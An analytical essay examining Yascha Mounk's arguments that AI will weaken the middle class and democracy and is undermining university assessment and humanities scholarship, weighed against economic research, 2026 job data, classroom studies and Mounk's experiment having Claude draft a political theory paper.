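Mounk's next book, *The Dispensable Human*, bases a political forecast on this economic one. The book comes out in May 2027. Until then, only the publisher's description is available, and it gives the steps of the argument but not the evidence for them.

Penguin Random House argues that professionals came to form the core of the middle class because skilled labour was scarce. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, would make their skills cheap. Many would lose their income and their sense of who they are. The middle class would then lose political power, because elites originally shared power out of a need to "co-opt a rising middle class".

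In *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*, Mounk explained this step with what he called an AI resource curse. A king who depends on taxes has reason to educate his subjects and to listen when they demand representation, while a king who can sell oil does not. Mounk thinks AI could similarly let the people at the top do without taxpayers and educated workers, and that drones and robots could eventually let them do without loyal soldiers. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* makes a similar argument and treats this independence from citizens as a more fundamental threat than deepfakes and disinformation.

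The publisher adds that AI will erode confidence in a shared truth and give despots new tools for surveillance. Mounk told Born, who runs a democracy programme at the Packard Foundation, that he worries less that people will believe fake videos than that they will stop trusting anything they see. The publisher also says that high-status professions will become harder to enter just as these careers have become a main source of identity, leaving many aspirants frustrated. This argument resembles the historian Peter Turchin's theory that societies become unstable when they produce many more candidates for elite positions than there are positions. It also extends to graduates Mounk's 2018 account of populism, which stressed fear of decline among people in routine jobs. Blocked careers give people more reason to rebel, but surveillance makes rebellion harder, and the publisher does not explain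 which effect Mounk expects to prevail.

### Why elites extended the vote

The political argument depends mostly on the claim about co-opting the middle class, which scholars dispute. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), emphasise the threat of revolution. When the poor are close to revolt, rulers can promise them money, but the poor know that the rulers may break that promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it gives the poor a say over future taxes and spending. On this account, elites give way to people who can hurt them, whether or not those people are middle class. AI could still weaken democracy, since a government with automated police and an economy that needs few workers has less to fear from riots and strikes.

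In *Retooling to help democracy revive*, Dizikes (2026) summarises Acemoglu's view that political participation widened in Britain, the United States and elsewhere as the industrial economy expanded and people tried to claim new rights.

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue instead that the pressure for democracy usually came from newly prosperous groups outside the ruling elite, who feared that an unaccountable state would take what they had earned. This is closer to the publisher's "rising middle class", but here the middle class demands protection for its property, whether or not elites want its help. Ansell and Samuels also argue that rising income inequality often favoured democracy because it reflected the growth of such groups, whereas concentrated land ownership made democracy less likely. On this account, AI would most endanger democracy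 if its profits went to a few owners, as rents from land once did, and no new group grew rich enough to challenge them.

Both theories explain how countries became democratic, while Mounk is worried about countries that already are. Their citizens have votes, parties and courts, which they can use before their economic power disappears. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. A weaker middle class plausibly makes democracy more fragile, but that does not mean elites could simply take it back.

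### David Autor on lost work and dignity

Autor is best known for his research on the "China trade shock", the surge of imports that accompanied China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Partly because of it, the United States lost about four million manufacturing jobs in seven years. These were few in a workforce of more than 155 million, but they were concentrated in particular places. Workers there could not move to another factory, so many left the labour force or took much worse-paid service jobs. Autor cites work by Amy Finkelstein that links these manufacturing losses, but not other job losses, to higher mortality among non-elderly men.

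Mounk suggested that such workers carry a psychic scar even if someone replaces their income. Autor agreed, saying that people want well-paid work rather than a consolation prize, and that a cheque cannot restore their self-esteem. He thinks most of these jobs would have disappeared eventually, but that losing them over a couple of decades would have done far less harm. This is a good reason to value slow diffusion of AI even if it eliminates jobs in the end. Autor told Mounk that the American political system had learned nothing from the episode. Congress has stopped funding Trade Adjustment Assistance, the only programme for workers displaced by trade.

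Autor thinks AI differs from earlier computers because it learns from examples, so it can perform tasks that people do without being able to state the rules. But he warns that a job's exposure to AI does not show whether the job will improve. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, so many more people could work as drivers and existing taxi drivers faced more competition. In accounting, by contrast, computers took over the bookkeeping and left people with planning and forecasting.

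In a 2024 paper, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor had made the hopeful case that AI could help people with moderate training make decisions that only expensive experts make now, much as nurse practitioners already do some of the work of doctors. He presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. His taxi example shows the difficulty, because expertise usually earns less when many more people can supply it. Mounk, who described himself as "just a political scientist who is speculating", asked him to consider a small caste of highly skilled decision-makers above a large pool of interchangeable workers. Autor accepted the premise as possible.

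Autor gave three reasons why machines have not displaced people as engines displaced horses: people are more flexible, they own capital and they vote. But he noted that workers' share of US national income has fallen by about eight percentage points, from above 60 per cent, and said a further drop of 20 points would be "pretty seismic". He worries most about what this would do to democracy. Most people now contribute to society through their work and taxes, and draw on it for education and pensions. If their labour lost its value, they would still have claims on society but would not seem to contribute anything, and they would depend on taxing a few rich people. Autor does not think this is the most likely outcome. His argument leads to the same conclusion as Mounk's but is simpler, because it does not depend on any theory of why elites first extended the vote.

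### Kelly Born on politics and the missing plan

Born describes AI's political effects as widening circles, from election administration and government services to public debate, the economy, geopolitics and catastrophic risks. She expects more benefit than harm in government services. San Francisco, for example, worked with Stanford researchers to review its federal reporting requirements and found that about 35 per cent went unused.

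Mounk was less confident. AI may help officials answer requests for documents, but it also lets anyone produce plausible objections to a building project. When Born raised the danger of bias, he replied that critics should compare an algorithm with the flawed decisions people make now, not with perfection. Born largely agreed, though she recalled a 2013 Michigan system that screened unemployment claims so inaccurately that it drove people into bankruptcy.

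The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily holds that AI mainly amplifies what political actors already do. This describes the inner circles well, since propagandists, lobbyists and officials already had their aims before chatbots existed. It is less helpful for understanding jobs, because a firm that automates office work is not pursuing a political aim. But if enough firms automate, they may change which groups have political power.

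Born's main complaint was that nobody has a plan for jobs. She described proposals for a universal basic income, a public stake in AI on the model of Alaska's oil dividend, more say for workers in how firms use AI, and guaranteed employment. None of these convinced Mounk, who objected to their cost and practical difficulty and doubted that they would give people's lives meaning. He thought that inventing jobs which AI could do equally well would be a short-term solution at best. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where there are unmet needs. This partly answers Mounk's objection to invented jobs, because people already need this work.

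### What the job market and the 2026 elections show so far

The largest current estimate of lost office work comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. In November 2026 they calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had kept to its 2005–19 trend, a shortfall of 4 to 5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

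The link to AI is uncertain. Irwin and Brown report the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that output in white-collar industries kept growing while they shed jobs, which could mean that AI was replacing workers or that firms had hired too many. For young workers, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) finds that a general decline in job openings explains more of the deterioration in their outcomes than any other factor, although demand for AI-related jobs accounts for a meaningful share.

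In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu looked for a jump in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might first be widespread enough to cause one. They found none, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the Census economists' results, because Fairlie and Wu studied all recent graduates, not only those with the most exposed degrees, and because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. The New York Fed put underemployment, the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not normally require a degree, at 42.5 per cent at the end of 2025, its highest level since 2020.

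So far this is a serious problem for some people starting their careers, not the collapse of skilled work that Mounk's book predicts. But his older theory of populism does not require a collapse, and AI became a campaign issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. Voters and their representatives could evidently still resist a very rich industry, as Autor would hope, but they did so when most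 people's labour was still in demand.

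## Universities, writing and the humanities

Mounk finds the same denial among his own colleagues. In November 2025 the Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper for American academics, asked 15 scholars and administrators how AI was changing universities. He expanded his answer into an essay for Persuasion, *Colleges Are Surrendering to AI*, which argues that students can now have ChatGPT do most of their assignments.

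Mounk accepts that the best students still write better essays than a chatbot. But grades have risen so much that anyone content with an A- or a B+ can cheat all the way to a degree, even at a top university. Problem sets, the usual assignment in the sciences, are no safer, since AI models have won top marks in mathematics olympiads.

Mounk thinks most professors have responded by ignoring the problem. Some believe that chatbots' real faults, such as inventing facts, make them useless for courses as demanding as theirs. Others know better but can rarely prove that a student cheated. Accusing a student is awkward and may provoke a formal complaint, and even when the accusation succeeds, the procedure is long and the punishment mild. Oral and handwritten exams would help, but they annoy students and take more work. Mounk suspects that professors will increasingly use AI for grading too, leaving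 both students and professors only pretending to do their work.

He still wants students to write, because "Writing is thinking." A speaker can be vague or skip a step in an argument without noticing, but the gap shows once the argument is on paper. He compares essays to the still lifes that art students draw. Few of the students will make a living from still lifes, but the practice teaches them skills they use in other work.

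### Splitting assessment in two

Mounk wants colleges to embrace AI and also protect students from it. In some courses students would work without digital tools, and in others they would learn to use AI as well as possible. His model is a pilot who can fly both a simple Cessna and a Boeing 787.

He planned to try this in two undergraduate seminars at Johns Hopkins the following term. Students would take the first in-person exam he had given there, with three hours to write three essays by hand on the course's main themes. They could use AI freely for the final research paper if they documented how, and he would grade the paper only on whether it made a meaningful intellectual contribution. He does not appear to have published an account of how the seminars went.

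Mounk's plan for a three-hour handwritten exam fits poorly with his reason for teaching writing. If writing helps because it exposes weak reasoning, students need time to find the weakness and repair it. The exam gives them little time for that, while a research paper gives them weeks but they can have AI make the repairs. Mounk also says the best-prepared students will have written "plenty of traditional essays" unaided, but the exam has them write only three, in one sitting. One reader suggested using computers without an internet connection instead of pen and paper, so that students could at least rearrange their arguments.

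Mounk's essay doesn't give teachers a way to decide which tools to allow in which course. Narayanan, co-author of the "normal technology" argument, offers one in the forum *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). He wants universities to separate essential skills from incidental ones. Schools still teach children arithmetic, but calculus students use calculators because arithmetic is incidental to what they are learning.

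Bender rejects the AI half of the proposal. She attributes the claim that students must master prompting to technology companies desperate to recover their investment. That motive may explain the advertising, but it does not show that the skill is useless. One of Mounk's readers made a better objection using Mounk's own analogy. Learning to switch on an autopilot is easy, but learning to fly well enough to know when the autopilot is wrong takes training. On this view, students mostly learn to use AI well by learning their subject without it.

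The philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, has gone further than Mounk would. Its faculty voted unanimously to forbid AI for any purpose in its courses, including summarising readings and finding ideas, as Weinberg (2026) reports in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*. The ban is consistent, but professors still face the problem Mounk describes of proving that students used AI for work done at home.

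### What happened in classrooms

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, unintentionally tested the claim that take-home work no longer measures learning. After two people died in a shooting on campus in December 2025, he wanted to spare students the stress of a supervised midterm, so he gave his advanced course in mathematical economics a closed-book exam to take at home. According to Fortune (2026), 40 of the 86 students scored 100.

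The class averaged 96 per cent, compared with 65 to 80 per cent in earlier years. Serrano gave ChatGPT the questions and got answers nearly identical to the students', including a convoluted proof that many of them had used instead of the obvious one. He then held the final exam in person. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that 18 students dropped the course, nine missed the exam, 19 failed, and the average was 48.6 per cent.

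The two exams had different questions, so the fall of 47 points does not measure cheating alone. A better comparison is with earlier finals, whose average had never been below 65 per cent, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026). The students evidently knew less than their predecessors. Reliance on AI during the term is a likely reason, though the shooting may also have affected their work. Brown's response resembled the one Mounk had described. Administrators told Serrano to report each case individually, and a university committee on AI advised professors to "de-emphasize punishment".

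Two much larger studies that The Decoder summarises suggest the same thing. Berkeley researchers examined more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing or programming, and the effect was concentrated in unsupervised homework. In central China, researchers followed more than 26,000 school students for 30 months. Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. This kind of tracking cannot fully separate the effect of AI from whatever led students to rely on it.

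Evidence on teaching students to use AI is more encouraging, but there is less of it. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Christian Rojas taught the same economics course to two sections in one semester. He encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI, with guidance, and required them to disclose it. He banned AI for the 28 students in the other, who received advice on studying without it. Both sections took handwritten exams without notes or technology. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. Students in the AI section participated more in class and said they spent less time on homework and exam preparation.

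This does not show that AI is harmless. A simple comparison of groups this small would reliably detect only gaps of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is very large for a change in teaching. Rojas also acknowledges in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that students in both sections used AI on their take-home essays. He was therefore comparing guided use with a ban that students could evade.

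In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had more control over what students did. Undergraduates at a supervised session studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, and the researchers randomly chose who could use AI. They then tested everyone without AI, immediately and a week later. Students with access to AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage after a week. The gain lasted among those who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

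The second result supports Mounk's view that students lose something when AI does their writing. But students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and on average they learned more. So writing may not be the best way to learn about a new topic, even if it is the best way to learn to argue. A test one week later does not measure how years of writing essays affect someone's reasoning.

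### A political theory paper in under two hours

In February 2026 Mounk turned from students' essays to professors' articles in *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*. He argued against people who call AI a stochastic parrot and conclude that it can never contribute anything original. He complained that these people, when pressed, keep changing what they mean by creativity or define it as something only humans have. He proposed testing whether AI could make a new, interesting and plausible argument in political theory. He felt qualified to judge the result, having trained in the field for most of a decade.

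Mounk asked Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, to help him write a paper that a leading journal could publish. Claude looked at recent articles and proposed five ideas, and he chose one. He then uploaded two papers from the journal Political Theory and asked for an outline that followed the field's conventions. Claude wrote the paper section by section, and Mounk gave one round of general comments on each. For example, he thought the section on John Stuart Mill gave too much space to familiar arguments for free speech, and he asked for quotations from more obscure texts such as letters. The process took less than two hours, most of which he spent reading. He checked only a few references, although Claude had warned that some page numbers and quotations needed checking.

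Claude argued that companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI exercise "epistemic domination", an unaccountable power to shape the information, framings and questions that citizens use to form judgements. It presented Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville as early theorists of this power, and concluded that self-government requires both fair political procedures and protection of the conditions in which people think.

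Mounk did not find the paper especially original, but he was confident that a serious journal would publish it after minor revisions. He wrote that he would have respected a fellow doctoral student more for presenting it. He concluded that academic careers in the humanities reward the wrong thing. In his view, professors at top universities care more about contributing to niche debates that few colleagues will read than about teaching. He thought this had always been absurd and becomes "totally indefensible" once AI can write the articles.

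At the same time, Mounk expects the humanities to matter more than ever, because people will need help finding a place in a world that needs them less and understanding what remains distinctively human. But they may well seek that help without enrolling in degrees, and he himself notes that student numbers are shrinking.

### What one unsubmitted paper can show

The draft was not ready to submit. Its first footnote contains a placeholder instead of a citation, and another contains an instruction to verify the wording of a letter from Mill, though an author could fix both in an afternoon.

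The paper's originality is harder to judge. Scholars had already used the term "epistemic domination", including Keith Raymond Harris in a 2022 article of that name, which Claude attributed to "Kiefer Roberts Harris". Claude said that earlier writers were mainly concerned with one community's knowledge displacing another's, whereas Claude used the term to mean control over the sources everyone in a society relies on. A specialist might consider this a contribution or a new label for existing worries about technology companies. One of Mounk's readers thought the paper had merely joined two familiar ideas and surrounded them with famous names.

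Other readers objected that Mounk had written the paper himself with a very fast assistant. They argued that he knew which of the five ideas was promising, which journal to imitate and which passages of Mill would bore a referee. In their view, AI makes experts far more productive but does not replace them, and the problem is how beginners will become experts if AI does the work they used to learn from. Mounk called his guidance "very minimal". He could have tested this by having Claude write a second paper without his comments, or by giving the same task to someone with no training in the field.

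Mounk was also a poor judge of the paper, since he knew AI had written it and wanted it to succeed. He considered submitting it to a journal under false pretences, as the physicist Alan Sokal once did with a nonsense article, but decided against it because the ethics are disputed. Anonymous referees would have known the specialist literature and had no stake in the result. Even so, a single decision would prove little, especially a rejection, since journals sometimes publish weak papers and leading ones reject nearly everything. A convincing test would be to submit a batch of AI papers alongside human ones and compare the acceptance rates.

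If Mounk is right about the paper, he has also undermined his plan to grade his seminar's research papers only on their intellectual contribution, because a student could now use Claude to produce that contribution without adding much of their own. He would have to rely on students' own records of how they used AI, or question them about their papers in person.

### Journals, prestige and the purpose of scholarship

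The philosopher Eric Schliesser replied the next day in *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*. He largely accepted Mounk's claim about what AI could do and asked what would happen to academic jobs. The best journals in philosophy and political theory accept very few papers, and universities use publication in them as a signal when hiring and promoting. Schliesser has long thought that this system slows the growth of knowledge and gives a few senior scholars too much power. He would welcome separating the publication of ideas from the distribution of prestige, though he admits he would miss getting credit for his own work.

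He doubts that teaching could take over the journals' role. Prestige requires scarcity, and a skill brings prestige only if observers can make fine distinctions between the people who have it. Teaching and mentoring, however valuable, mostly don't meet these conditions. Mounk wants professors to care more about their students, but he does not explain how universities would then choose between hundreds of applicants for a post. Unless someone solves this problem, universities may find another scarce thing to reward. Schliesser suspects that some fields are already turning to work that AI does badly, such as research on objects nobody has written about yet.

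Mounk's conclusion also assumes that only an article's text matters. Eric Schwitzgebel disputes this in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He argues that an expert's choice to write something is evidence that the idea deserves attention, and that exactly the same words from a language model would be weaker evidence. In its AI policy, the philosophy of science journal BJPS (2026) describes philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons" and as aiming at understanding, not merely at producing truths.

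This is a good reason for people to keep doing philosophy, but a weaker defence of the present system, because a professor can gain understanding without publishing an article that hardly anyone reads. Schwitzgebel's argument also works only while readers can tell who wrote what.

### Tests since February

The best-known later case is an article that Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, published in Philosophy & Public Affairs in July 2026. Claude wrote most of it. Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, and he compares himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. This shows that a leading journal will print prose written largely by AI, but the journal knew about Claude's part (Svensson 2026, *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*). It published the article partly to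 start a debate about such work, according to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*. Within weeks the journal banned AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*).

Other philosophers are publishing AI text without such announcements. Max Noichl of Utrecht University ran an AI detector on 11,957 published philosophy papers. He set it to flag no more than 1 per cent of the papers from 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), he estimates that 12 per cent of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Referees clearly let AI prose through, but the detector also flags papers that an author wrote and then had AI polish or translate, so the figure does not show how often AI supplied the argument.

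A small study of 16 philosophy scholars gives some support to Mounk's complaint that sceptics keep changing their arguments. Researchers interviewed the scholars over three years and had them assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that as the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been protecting their profession, but they may also have learned from seeing a machine write competent prose that they had always valued something else.

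Two competitions could provide better evidence. Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore organised one to measure AI's philosophical ability in public, and Weinberg (2026) describes in *A Request from an AI* how an AI agent wrote to him for help entering it. The Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind in 2027 for essays written with or without AI. Entrants must remove anything that would reveal whether they used it, Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*. This is close to the blind comparison that Mounk's experiment lacked. However, entrants will decide whether their own essays count as AI-assisted, and the best ideas in a winning essay could still come from a person.
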